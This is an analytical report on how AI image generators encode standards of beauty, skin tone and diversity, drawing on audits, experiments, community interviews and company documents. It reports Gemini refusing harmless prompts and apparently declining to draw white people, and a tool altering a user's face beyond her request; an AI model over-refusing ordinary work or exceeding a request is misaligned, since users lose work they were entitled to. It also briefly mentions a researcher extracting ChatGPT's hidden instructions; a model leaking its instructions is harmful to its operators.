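A generator might also enforce a standard of beauty by failing to draw features that people consider ugly, even when a user asks for them. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, tested this with 5,984 images from two generators, using prompts such as "A man with a hooked nose". Sixty people rated 1,200 of the images, with three raters for each. The raters were women and non-binary people in the UK, aged 18 to 35, who often used visual social media.

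The researchers asked the language model GPT-4 for adjectives to use in positive, negative and neutral descriptions. A straight nose was categorized as positive and a hooked nose as negative. The study therefore started from one particular standard of looks, although many people would recognize it.

The evidence that generators erase ugly features was mixed. Some pictures clearly failed to match their prompts. A request for a woman with narrow lips produced women with fuller lips, and a request for a man with deep wrinkles produced some men who didn't appear to have any. But on average, there was no reliable difference in how well pictures matched positive, negative and neutral descriptions. A generator may fail to draw narrow lips just because it is bad at following detailed instructions.

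The raters' agreement with one another is more informative for the question of objectivity. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Skin tone | 0.77 |
| Age | 0.67 |
| Match with the prompt | 0.49 |
| Whether the image looked exaggeratedly ugly | 0.31 |
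| Whether it seemed to have a beauty filter | 0.30 |
| Social and economic status | 0.23 |

The raters agreed far more about skin tone and age than about ugliness. They were all young and lived in the same country, so differences between national cultures are unlikely to explain much of their disagreement. Personal taste may explain some of it, but the wording probably contributed too, because two people who both find a face ugly may disagree about whether it is *exaggeratedly* ugly.

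Raters in Dinkar and colleagues' study put 86.5% of the images in the three lighter Fitzpatrick types and judged 74% of the people to be between 18 and 34. The raters agreed fairly strongly on skin type and age but not on ugliness, so Dinkar and colleagues can be more confident in these figures than in an estimate of how many of the people were ugly.

### Where a standard of looks enters

An audit of finished pictures can't identify which stage of development made the faces attractive. Alvero and colleagues point out that successive releases differ in training data, filtering and tuning all at once.

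Some evidence suggests that learning from photographs doesn't explain the whole gap. On SCUT, faces from StyleGAN2, an older image generator, scored only 0.45 standard deviations above FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, while faces from the 27 newer generators scored 1.25 above it. The result was similar on MEBeauty but not on SwinFace. The newer generators didn't learn from FFHQ, however, so the comparison can't show whether different photographs, filtering or tuning accounts for the rest of the gap.

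Filtering is one stage at which outsiders can trace whose taste a developer used. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which Taylor and colleagues audited, gives a picture a score for aesthetic quality. Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on a dataset that this scorer had selected. The scorer itself learned from three sets of ratings:

| Pictures | Number | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|
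| Entries in online photography contests | 255,530 | Members of an English-language photography website |
| AI-generated images | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| Images for teaching the scorer about logos and text | 26,730 | 18 volunteers |

In the set of AI-generated images, the typical image had only one rating, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. Christoph Schuhmann, the German teacher who founded LAION, built the scorer and gave the three sets equal weight because this suited what he called his "subjective taste". He invited others to improve on it.

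Another weakness of the contest ratings was that photographers judged how good a picture was for a particular theme. A 7 for a skyscape and a 7 for a portrait therefore did not mean the same thing, but the scorer treated them as equivalent.

The raters' scores affected which people appeared in the training data, even though none of the raters had to say which faces were good-looking. Developers often keep only pictures that score at least 6.5. Taylor and colleagues found that pictures whose captions mentioned women passed this threshold more often than expected, while those whose captions mentioned men passed less often. Raters may have given higher scores to flattering pictures of women, but the audit didn't examine the attractiveness of the people shown.

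The captions don't explain the racial pattern in Alvero and colleagues' audit. Pictures were more likely to pass the filter if their captions mentioned African or Asian people than if they mentioned European or Caucasian people. This comparison may be misleading because captions seldom mention that someone is white, but it is not evidence that the filter removed black people.

The evidence of cultural bias is stronger for art. Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and none of the 6,191 from the department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas reached 6. However, none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works reached 6.5, and only one of the 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects did. The scorer gives higher scores to paintings, prints and photographs than to objects, which explains some of the apparent cultural bias.

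A standard of attractiveness can also enter when someone uses a finished generator. Many generators accept a *negative prompt*, a list of things to leave out. Dinkar and colleagues found that the developers of one realistic image generator recommended a list that included "ugly" along with terms like "bad anatomy". A user who copies the list is also asking for better-looking people, though the developers may only have wanted to prevent malformed limbs.

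### Experiments on exposure

So far, the audits have covered what generators produce, not whether the pictures affect anyone. Researchers can test for effects by showing different pictures to different people.

Alvero and colleagues had 570 American adults assess applicants for a job as a customer success associate. Everyone began by rating the same four candidates. The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups. Each group saw eight profiles with one kind of picture: unedited photographs of real people, retouched versions of those photographs, or attractive AI-generated faces. All three groups also saw the same twelve other candidates, with photographs of real people, mixed in among the eight.

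The AI-generated faces lowered the ratings of these twelve candidates:

| Pictures in the other profiles | Real candidates advanced to interview | Hireability (1–7) | Trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 77.4% | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | 5.26 | 5.23 |
| AI-generated faces | 72.5% | 5.07 | 5.00 |

Participants who had seen the generated faces advanced about 5 fewer out of every 100 real candidates, although the qualifications and photographs were identical. The differences in all three outcomes are statistically significant, but those for hireability and interviews are close to the usual cutoff, so the true effects could be much smaller.

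The experiment shows that the set of generated pictures had an effect, but not that their attractiveness caused it. The generated faces averaged 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness in the earlier ratings, while the unedited photographs averaged 2.99. The generated faces also looked more polished, and the two sets had different racial compositions. The retouching was very slight, so its lack of effect doesn't show that AI-generated faces are worse than equally attractive photographs. A better test would use real and generated faces with the same attractiveness ratings and the same mix of races.

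The result also doesn't apply to typical generated faces. The researchers had picked the eight for their high ratings, and even GPT Image 1.5, the highest-rated generator, averaged only 5.16. The effect didn't clearly grow as participants saw more generated faces, so the result doesn't show that exposure accumulates. The experiment took place in a single session, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts.

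In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) studied beliefs about groups rather than judgements of individuals. In one of their four experiments, Americans saw six generated pictures of people in an occupation, such as chefs, who were either all white or from six different racial groups. Participants then estimated the percentage of American chefs who are white. The other three used the same method for the share of men in an occupation, the share of Middle Eastern men with beards, and the share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads.

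Compared with people who had seen no pictures, those who saw the varied sets gave lower estimates in all four experiments. Those who saw the uniform sets gave higher estimates in every experiment except the one on the share of white people in an occupation. Telling participants that the pictures came from an AI rather than an artist made no significant difference, so labelling generated images may not prevent the effect. However, participants answered straight after seeing the pictures, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

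AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but that is correct only if the original estimates were too high. If 60% of the people in an occupation are white, participants who guess 65% without pictures and 50% after seeing a varied set have gone from an error of 5 points to an error of 10. The experiment establishes that pictures change beliefs, but the new beliefs are more accurate only if they are closer to the real figures.

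### Testing for harm without agreeing on beauty

Neither experiment depended on knowing who is really beautiful. Alvero and colleagues needed only to compare how two randomly chosen groups treated the same candidates. They used attractiveness ratings to choose the generated faces, but even if those ratings reflected a passing American fashion, the candidates would still have lost interviews. Someone who thinks beauty is objective and someone who thinks it is relative to culture should therefore accept the same estimate of the effect.

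The experiment can't show by itself that the effect is harmful, because it doesn't establish how many of the candidates deserved an interview. An employer might say that the participants who saw ordinary photographs were too generous, and that 72.5% was closer to the right proportion to interview.

A critic can answer without knowing the right number. The candidates had the same qualifications in both groups, so the difference came from other people's pictures, which have nothing to do with how well a candidate would do the job. The critic assumes that employers should not let irrelevant factors affect their decisions. Many people who disagree about beauty accept that norm, but it is a moral claim that the experiment can't prove.

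The effect of lower ratings also depends on how employers choose whom to interview. If an employer interviews everyone above a certain standard, fewer people get interviews when every candidate's rating falls, but if the employer always interviews the best ten, lowering everyone's rating equally changes nothing. Participants in the experiment could advance as many candidates as they liked, so the results are more relevant to the first kind of employer.

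Judging image generators by a norm such as parity of participation would require different evidence, because that norm concerns whether some people have a lower standing than others. The hiring study found that generated faces lowered the ratings of real candidates on average. To show that these faces contribute to colorism, researchers would have to find that ratings fell more for darker-skinned candidates than for equally qualified lighter-skinned ones.

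## What the people depicted say

Researchers have asked people what they think of generated pictures of people like themselves, and the answers often conflict, sometimes within a group of three. Researchers asked them because a group's own members may seem the best authority on how a generator should draw them if no outside fact settles the question. Members notice details that outsiders miss, and they have to live with the impression the pictures make on everyone else.

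### An audit by East Asian users

*Imagining the Far East* (Lan, An and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 20 Chinese, 9 Korean and 7 Japanese participants, 25 of them women. Their average age was 23, all had a university education, and they took part individually in China. Their task was "drawing an attractive East Asian woman" with DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. They wrote their own prompts, with some suggested keywords to start, and produced 675 images. Because the task specified attractiveness, the results concern the generators' defaults for an attractive woman, not for women in general.

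The researchers then asked participants to describe their ideal East Asian woman and to go through their images one by one, explaining any bias they saw. Participants were satisfied with 43.7% of the images, and nobody was satisfied with the first one they got. Two researchers independently labelled each complaint by the feature it concerned, such as lips or clothing, and by the participant's explanation of what was wrong. They built their list of categories from the answers instead of fixing it beforehand, then compared their labels and settled the differences. This produced 18 kinds of complaint in four groups:

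| Group | Complaints | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Westernization | 144 | Western make-up (27), bony or sharp face (24), tanned skin (15), big smile (14) |
| Sexualization and feminization | 64 | revealing clothes (15), porcelain skin (12), youth (10), slenderness (5) |
| Overuse or misuse of cultural symbols | 63 | ancient or exotic dress and settings (25) |
| Racial stereotype | 13 | slanted eyes (13) |

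Some of these complaints are about pictures that didn't match their prompts, which anyone could check whatever their standards of beauty. One participant asked for a middle-aged Chinese woman, but the generators either drew a young one or awkwardly added a few wrinkles. Another asked for a plump woman, and even specified a weight of 80 kg, but kept getting slim ones.

Other complaints depend on what the participant expected. A Korean participant found one woman's features too Western because her eyes seemed too large. A Chinese participant said that showing a lot of teeth was neither a common nor an ideal expression for East Asian women. A large collection of photographs could show whether such smiles are common, but not whether they are ideal.

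Eyes could seem either too Western or stereotypically East Asian. The researchers listed double eyelids, a crease that many East Asians lack, as a sign of Westernization, while one Chinese participant saw eyes with single eyelids and upturned corners as a possible stereotype. Some participants accepted that certain East Asians have slanted eyes, but still wanted the generators to play them down or draw prettier ones. Their objection is understandable, since Westerners have long used slanted eyes to mock East Asians, but a developer who acted on it would leave out some real people's faces.

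### Whether tanned skin is a mistake

The 15 complaints about skin tone concerned skin that the researchers describe as tanned wheat or chocolate. Participants who complained may have meant that the images were inaccurate, because East Asian women seldom look like that, or that they fell short of an ideal, because an attractive woman should be paler. Critics of colorism could accept the first complaint but would reject the second.

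The interviews contain evidence for both readings. "Fair", referring to skin, was among the adjectives participants used most often for their ideal woman, and a Japanese participant wanted skin "a bit whiter than yellow". But a Chinese participant said one woman's very dark skin was "not East Asian", which is a claim about what East Asians look like. Another called a generated woman beautiful but said she looked Southeast Asian, so that participant's complaint wasn't about her attractiveness.

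The two readings can be hard to separate even within one person. Someone who thinks of dark skin as foreign may sincerely judge a picture of a tanned Chinese woman inaccurate, although many Chinese women are tanned. The 12 complaints about porcelain skin show that participants didn't simply want the palest faces possible. The complaints could equally reflect a wish for realistic skin or an ideal of natural-looking fairness.

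Lan and colleagues classify tanned skin as Westernization. Zhan and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since the European men favoured darker skin and the Chinese men lighter. However, the participant who objected to very dark skin compared it to the skin of someone with black and white ancestry, and others complained of faces that looked Thai or Southeast Asian. These participants may have been distinguishing themselves from darker-skinned neighbours as much as from the West.

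The study shows that the generators often failed to match what these participants expected of an attractive East Asian woman. It can't show that the women in the images were too dark for East Asia, because nobody measured their skin tone or compared it with a population. It also can't show that the complaints were colorist.

A follow-up study could mix the generated faces with photographs of real East Asian women of many skin tones, and ask participants whether each woman could come from their country and, separately, whether she is attractive. If participants recognised tanned women as compatriots but rated them less attractive, their complaint would be about a beauty ideal. If they took real compatriots for foreigners, they would be wrong about what women from their country look like. If they accepted the photographs but rejected generated faces of the same skin tone, the problem with the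 generated faces would be something other than skin tone.

### Dark skin in pictures of South Asians

People can object to how a generator draws dark skin without preferring pale skin. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who identified with Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. The researchers ran 120 prompts suggested by the participants through four generators. The prompt "Toddler in marketplace" produced white-skinned toddlers in Western-looking grocery stores, and white people appeared even in some pictures of street food in Varanasi and Lahore.

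In these groups, an Indian participant criticised the media's habit of showing South Asian men as excessively brown-skinned. A Pakistani participant criticised generated pictures for showing "ill-defined generic dark bodies", and compared them to early photographs, which were lit and developed to suit white skin. The first participant objected to exaggerating dark skin to make people look exotic, and the second to drawing it badly. Neither criticism implies that lighter skin is better. Some of the complaints about tanned East Asian women may have been similar, although a stated ideal of fair skin makes that harder to assume.

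*I don't see myself represented here at all* (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, 2024) cites another 2024 study led by Ghosh, which also found Orientalized depictions of Indian cultures. Orientalism is a Western habit of portraying Asia as exotic and backward. But Qadri and colleagues' participants found that the pictures can also favour one part of a group over the rest. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis complained that "South Asian" people looked Indian, a point the Indian groups made less forcefully. Within India, the pictures favoured upper-caste, northern culture. A Dalit academic, from the community at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, described in detail how the pictures associated Dalits with dirt and poverty, which other participants did not.

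The answers researchers get from a group depend on which members they ask. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that requiring English probably skewed their sample towards upper-class city dwellers.

### Disagreement within groups

*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of disagreement. After workshops with 34 people, the researchers asked small groups from eight countries, usually three people each, to judge Google Gemini's pictures of their own countries. Average agreement within the groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance level), ranged from 0.53 for Pakistan to −0.06 for Nigeria, with Ireland at 0.42 and South Korea at 0.01.

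The Nigerian group disagreed about a picture of "a person in Nigeria". The only woman, also the only member still living in Nigeria, was dissatisfied with it and found it demeaning, while the two men were satisfied and didn't find it demeaning. In the South Korean group, the youngest member objected that the pictures perpetuated the ideal of double eyelids and reinforced the country's lookism, while the other two, both 57, found nothing demeaning. She was objecting to a Korean ideal, so a developer who deferred to "Koreans" would have had to choose between her and the others.

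The Irish and Pakistani groups, which agreed more, each consisted of women of similar age. Kiden and colleagues suggest that similar people agree more, and recommend diverse groups because they bring out differences. A developer could get a clear answer by choosing similar people, but the clarity would come from that choice.

Whether an image offends people also depends on more than what it shows. The Swiss group found every image of Switzerland stereotyped but none demeaning, because the country promotes the same idealised image to tourists. The Ugandans found 60% of their images demeaning, and complained that the images showed grass-thatched huts and rural poverty even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala.

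People interviewed in other regions have mostly said that the pictures lack variety. Ghosh and colleagues showed 14 people sets of 50 pictures, generated by Stable Diffusion, of people of their nationality or gender. An Argentinian man said that his country's black and brown people were missing. A Venezuelan woman complained that the women all had the same nose. She was also angry at how sexualized the pictures were, as were a Mexican woman and an Egyptian woman.

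Two of the interviewees, in effect, proposed a standard for who should appear in the pictures. An Indian man from a city accepted that most of the people should look rural, since most Indians are, but expected one or two pictures of people like himself. Roughly a third of Indians live in cities, so pictures that matched the population would have included many more city dwellers than he asked for. An Indigenous woman from Bangladesh was upset to find nobody who looked like her. Pictures that match a population can easily miss a small community, so guaranteeing her a place would require a rule that small groups be included, in addition to accuracy.

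Studies like these are good at finding errors that outsiders would miss. In Kiden and colleagues' Swiss group, only the one Swiss German noticed that a picture of a Swiss person showed Bavarian lederhosen. Interviews can also establish that a picture offended someone, and why. For this purpose, *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had 19 people from five African communities mark the exact parts of the pictures and text they were judging in 199 AI-generated stories. The participants then explained in 15 focus groups why they agreed or disagreed.

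Small studies can't show how common a view is. Even if Lan and colleagues' 15 complaints about tanned skin came from 15 different people, and their 36 participants were a random sample of East Asians, the true share who would complain could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly three fifths. But the participants were young, educated volunteers who could write prompts in English. Ghosh and colleagues decline to treat their interviewees as representing their cultures, partly because they think it unfair to expect anyone to be a perfect spokesperson.

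### What the public wants

Researchers can use a large survey to estimate how common a view is and to ask people directly which reference distribution they prefer. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, surveyed 719 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants estimated the share of men or women in six categories, including CEOs, nurses and thieves. Each then saw 11 pictures of ten people from one category, ranging from no women to all women, and said which mix was appropriate.

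Only 5% chose equal numbers when they believed the real numbers were unequal. Another 12% wanted the less common sex to be the majority, and 14% wanted only the more common sex, perhaps because they thought a picture should show a typical example. The largest of these groups, 26%, chose exactly the mix they believed to be real, and many others were only one person in ten away from it. Women answered much as men did. Participants did move towards balance in some cases. For example, they estimated that 80% of CEOs are men, but on average wanted about 66% of the CEOs in the pictures to be men.

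This is evidence that Americans prefer accuracy to equal shares, but the result may not extend to skin tone, which the survey didn't cover. The questions specified the United States, whereas a prompt for "a person" could mean someone from anywhere. Respondents also matched the pictures to their own beliefs, which may be wrong. They estimated that about 20% of CEOs are women, while Richter and colleagues give a figure of roughly 10% for the 500 largest American companies. The researchers say that users' preferences don't settle what is ethically appropriate.

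Some people also support following the user's surroundings. In *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026) had 177 people discuss and vote on what DALL-E should do with the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", which leaves both people's sex open. Participants from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Nigeria gave an average of 32% of their votes to tracking and applying each user's preferences, 21% to using more information about the user, and 13% to leaving the model alone. Blind participants in the United States gave these options 34%, 22% and 10%.

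Some participants defended a picture of a female nurse because nearly all the nurses in their country are women. Others wanted several pictures to choose from, or worried that with too much tailoring people would see less of other cultures and races. Participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops also suggested that generators could use a person's location or offer a range of settings.

People's stated preferences can change when they see an alternative. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), one participant said that light-skinned people with Western features matched their idea of "a beautiful person", but then preferred a more diverse set of images. The participant may have discovered a real preference, or may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Either way, a developer who asked only the first question would have recorded light skin and Western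 features as this participant's standard.

### Whether developers should defer

The best argument for deferring to the people depicted is that members of a group know things that developers don't. A Rohingya man from Myanmar told Kiden and colleagues that he had tried almost every AI platform and none could draw Rohingya faces correctly. Few people outside his community could have noticed the errors. Deference also gives some control to people whom outsiders have usually portrayed without asking, and developers don't need a theory of what makes a picture correct.

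One way to defer to a community's judgements on a large scale is to train a model on them. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) does this for three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Each organisation collected 400 photographs showing how its members wished to appear. Its chosen leader then rated up to 300 generated pictures from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a scorer to predict the ratings. The scorers matched these ratings significantly better than standard automated measures.

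It is clear whose judgement this method uses, and the leaders consulted their members first. But the scorer learns how one person applies the group's wishes, so its agreement with that person's ratings isn't evidence of how other members would have rated the pictures. The wishes also go beyond accuracy. The Kenyan blind organisation wanted pictures of blind students getting an education and starting careers, to counter the belief that educating them is pointless.

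That seems a good reason to show people at their best, but the same method would also serve a less admirable ideal. If a community's leader preferred fair skin, the scorer could learn to give darker-skinned members lower scores, and a developer who used it as a filter would remove them from the pictures. Respect for the community can't justify leaving them out, because they belong to it too. A developer has more reason to defer to "our faces don't look like that", which other members can check, than to "our women should be paler", which sets a standard for people who may not accept it.

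Deferring to the people depicted is hardest when some of them don't want any pictures at all. One of Kiden and colleagues' workshop participants suggested that generators should refuse to depict communities that choose to keep their information out of AI training. A Pakistani participant in Qadri and colleagues' study wondered whether it was better "to just opt out". Refusing would respect that choice, but it would also deny pictures to members who, like the Rohingya man, want one that looks like their own people.

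## Cases in which a company or a government chose a standard

Anyone who releases an image tool adopts a standard for the people in its pictures, even if only by leaving the default alone. How clearly a picture can violate a standard depends on whom it shows. A real woman's friends can compare an edited photograph of her with her actual face. Historians can check a picture of a Viking only against what they know about Vikings in general, and nobody can check a picture of "a person" until someone specifies what to compare it with.

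### Photographs of real people

In tests reported in October 2026, BBC Wales asked five AI tools to "make this person normal" in photographs of people with visible differences, a term that covers scars, birthmarks and skin conditions. According to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok at first removed the differences and left the clothing and hair unchanged, while Claude and Meta AI refused. Gemini refused to edit a second photograph, but ChatGPT and Grok made the change again. With so few attempts, the tests can show that a tool will make such edits, but not how often.

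The edited pictures are inaccurate likenesses because they don't show the person's visible difference, and a viewer can see this without a theory of beauty. The pictures may still follow the instruction, since the user asked for a change. But the user didn't say what to change, so each tool had to supply a meaning for "normal".

Katie Piper, a British television presenter who survived an acid attack in 2008, objected in July 2026 after people asked Grok to "make her look normal", as PinkNews' *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI* (2026) reports. She was challenging the idea of normality in the request, so a more skilful edit would not have answered her objection. In a request like this, "normal" mostly means "without what people regard as flaws", which is a judgement about looks. The word can also mean "common", and most people don't have a visible difference. The charity Changing Faces estimates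 that about five million people in the UK have one, or roughly 7%. But a tool that only made people more typical would also recolour red hair, which few users would expect.

The error is clearer when nobody asked for a different face. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes a tool that added the dog but also altered her face, so the result was neither an accurate likeness nor what she had requested. Rhiannon Morgan, a Welsh woman with a rare genetic skin condition, found a picture of herself in a workplace newsletter with smoother skin and without the redness and hard skin on her hands. Someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the pictures. The design company Canva told reporters that its software doesn't retouch photos automatically and that it was investigating, but the picture was inaccurate whatever the cause.

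Skin tone seems harder to judge, because light and cameras change how skin looks. Michelle (2026), in *Nigerian-Australian Model Says AI Lightened His Skin And Eyes*, reports a complaint by the model Elii Emeghebo about a campaign for the menswear retailer Peter Jackson. A pale-looking picture of him wouldn't prove the complaint, but comparing an edited photograph with its original avoids most of the difficulties of measuring skin from a picture. If a man's face is ten L* points lighter in the edited version while his suit and the wall behind him are unchanged, brighter lighting can't be the explanation.

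A vague word in a prompt can also change someone's apparent race. Dazed describes a social media post by an Asian woman who asked ChatGPT to make her picture look "more professional" and got back an image in which she looked more white. This is a single anecdote, but it resembles the "normal" cases because the user named a quality and the tool generated a face to match.

Stanford University used AI to replace a Hispanic male student in an official photograph with a black female student, according to gen-ai.news' *Stanford AI-Edits Photo to Change Student's Race and Gender* (2026). The university didn't tell the students, and the edit broke the university's rules on altering images. Someone who wants to see more black women in Stanford's publicity can still agree that the edited photograph is inaccurate about who was there.

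People may welcome some inaccuracies in pictures of themselves. Many would be glad if a tool removed a pimple from their wedding photograph. Their consent affects whether the edit wrongs them, but it doesn't make the picture more accurate.

### Gemini's historical figures

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reports that, within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of black Nazi soldiers and black Vikings and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", and that Google stopped Gemini from generating people.

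Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. He wrote that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity, but that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what the prompt describes.

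Google's tuning of Gemini "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model became so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts. Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people while it worked on a better version. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

These faults violate different standards. Drawing black Nazi soldiers is historically inaccurate. Refusing to draw white people while agreeing to draw others would treat like cases differently, which would be a fault even if every picture Gemini produced were accurate.

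Historical records limit which pictures are correct, but more tightly for some subjects than for others. Painters left portraits of George Washington, so a picture of him can get his face wrong. We have no portrait of an unnamed Viking, so many different faces would be acceptable. Even an improbable face isn't always an error, because most large groups have had a few unusual members. The pattern across many pictures is better evidence of error than any single picture. If one soldier in a thousand in some army was black, a set of four accurate pictures would include a black soldier about 0.4% of the time. A generator that included one in most sets would be badly wrong, even if every soldier it showed could have existed.

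The episode also shows that a prompt can imply a feature without mentioning it. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention skin tone, but anyone who knows the history will expect nearly all the faces to be white. A rule that varies skin tone whenever the prompt doesn't mention it will therefore fail on prompts like this one.

One clear counterexample like this is enough to refute the rule "always show a range", but not the rule "show a range when the context allows it", which Google continued to defend. The screenshots also don't show how often Gemini made such mistakes, because people share startling images, such as a black Viking, and rarely post unremarkable ones.

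OpenAI later began testing for the same kind of mistake. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for GPT-4o's image generator, describes prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which the company expects no variation in race. The people in the new generator's images matched OpenAI's expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for the older DALL·E 3. Another test prompt was "A stereotypical Indian person", which is a strange test of realism because a stereotype can be widely recognised without being accurate.

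The same document treats more variation as an improvement for "a doctor" and any variation as an error for the founding fathers. Both seem reasonable, but someone at OpenAI has to decide which prompts belong in which test. "A medieval English farmer" is easy to assign. "A Londoner" or "a Roman soldier" would need more thought, because these prompts refer to mixed populations and a designer could plausibly expect too much variation or too little.

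### OpenAI's changing standard for a generic person

In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 so that the people in its images would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The change applied when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, and the company's example was "firefighter". After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

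This figure is based on users' judgments of whether the people looked diverse, not on whether each group had its correct share. It is also a relative increase, so it could mean that the proportion of users who noticed diversity rose from 1% to 12%, or from 5% to 60%. The world's population is an odd reference for firefighters, since about half of the world's people are women but far fewer than half of its firefighters are. Pictures of firefighters can't match both populations, and OpenAI's wording favoured the world's population over the profession's.

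Early testers' pictures from the next version, DALL·E 3, mostly showed young white women, so OpenAI told ChatGPT to rewrite prompts to describe more varied people. OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how well they carried out the company's "idealized behavior". The untuned version scored 60.8 and the released version scored 64.0. Having a second language model rewrite each prompt again raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI left this step out, citing delays and complexity among its reasons. Rewriting also had side effects, such as adding people to scenes that weren't supposed to have any.

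The ideal may have changed during this period. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) relays an account of instructions that the researcher Derek Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. The instructions, which were gone a month later, told it to give people different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". That standard differs from matching the world's population. With five ancestries listed, one of them white, 20% of the people would be white, nearly twice the 11% that Wei and colleagues estimated for the world.

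Equal shares also depend on which groups are on the list. In January 2024, a developer complained that the software had rewritten a request for a girl called Kate making pizza with friends. The new prompt specified Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, black and Middle Eastern children. It included no East Asian children, although East Asians are about a fifth of the world's population. One rewritten prompt isn't enough to establish the full list, but it shows that a group can look balanced and still leave many people out.

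By March 2025, OpenAI had stopped naming a target. The GPT-4o document says that its figures don't imply a "single 'correct'" balance of race or gender. It gives these results for prompts that describe one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor":

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
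| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI says that the newer generator "exhibits less bias" on all its measures. A company can consistently say this without having an exact target, just as a driver can know that she should turn back before she knows where to park. But the measures do favour a direction. One of them is Shannon entropy, which for k categories can be scaled as

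H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln k,

where pᵢ is the share of category i. It is 0 when everyone belongs to one category and 1 when all the shares are equal. For skin tone, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.50, which OpenAI counts as progress although it says it doesn't expect to reach either extreme.

Entropy doesn't depend on which group is common and which is rare. A generator that drew 90% of people with light skin and 10% with medium skin would score the same as one that drew 90% with very dark skin and 10% with medium skin. The score for race also rose from 0.13 to 0.36, even though the share of East Asians fell from 7% to 2%. Judged against the world's population, which OpenAI announced as its standard in 2022, the newer generator represented black people better and East Asians worse.

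The company also measured the share of prompts that produce more than one skin-tone category in 20 tries, which rose from 61% to 96%. A generator could still score about 96% while giving 85% of people light skin for every prompt, because 1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96.

OpenAI said that it eventually wanted to fit the default to each user's location, but the document doesn't say whether that would mean matching a country's population or its tastes. More recent documents don't pursue the idea. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor the one for version 2.5, published that September, has results on race, sex or skin tone. Both mainly report how well the company blocks forbidden content. Google's 2024 explanation also gave no target, only the aim of showing "a range of people". When Balestri audited both companies' generators in January 2026, a classifier labelled as white almost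 everyone they drew for a generic prompt.

None of these standards covers attractiveness. In 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that DALL·E 3 defaulted to "stereotypical and conventional ideals of beauty" and that this might make people unhappy with their bodies. But attractiveness was not among the four risks it built tests for, and its bias tests for GPT-4o covered only gender, race, skin tone and historical realism. One possible reason is that no census provides a target for attractiveness.

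### The US government's standard

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order about the AI that federal agencies buy. Its first example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of "the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings", which the order blames on training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. The order doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the order's examples with the 2024 controversies over Google's Gemini and a similar tool from Meta.

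The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

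The order's first example is about pictures, but the order binds agencies only when they buy large language models, which it defines as models that produce natural-language responses. In December 2025, the White House budget office explained how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which tells agencies to use the guidance for image tools "where practicable". For language models, agencies must obtain documents such as a usage policy and a model or system card, and must give users a way to report violations. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The rules for language models matter for pictures because a language model can rewrite a user's prompt before it reaches the image generator.

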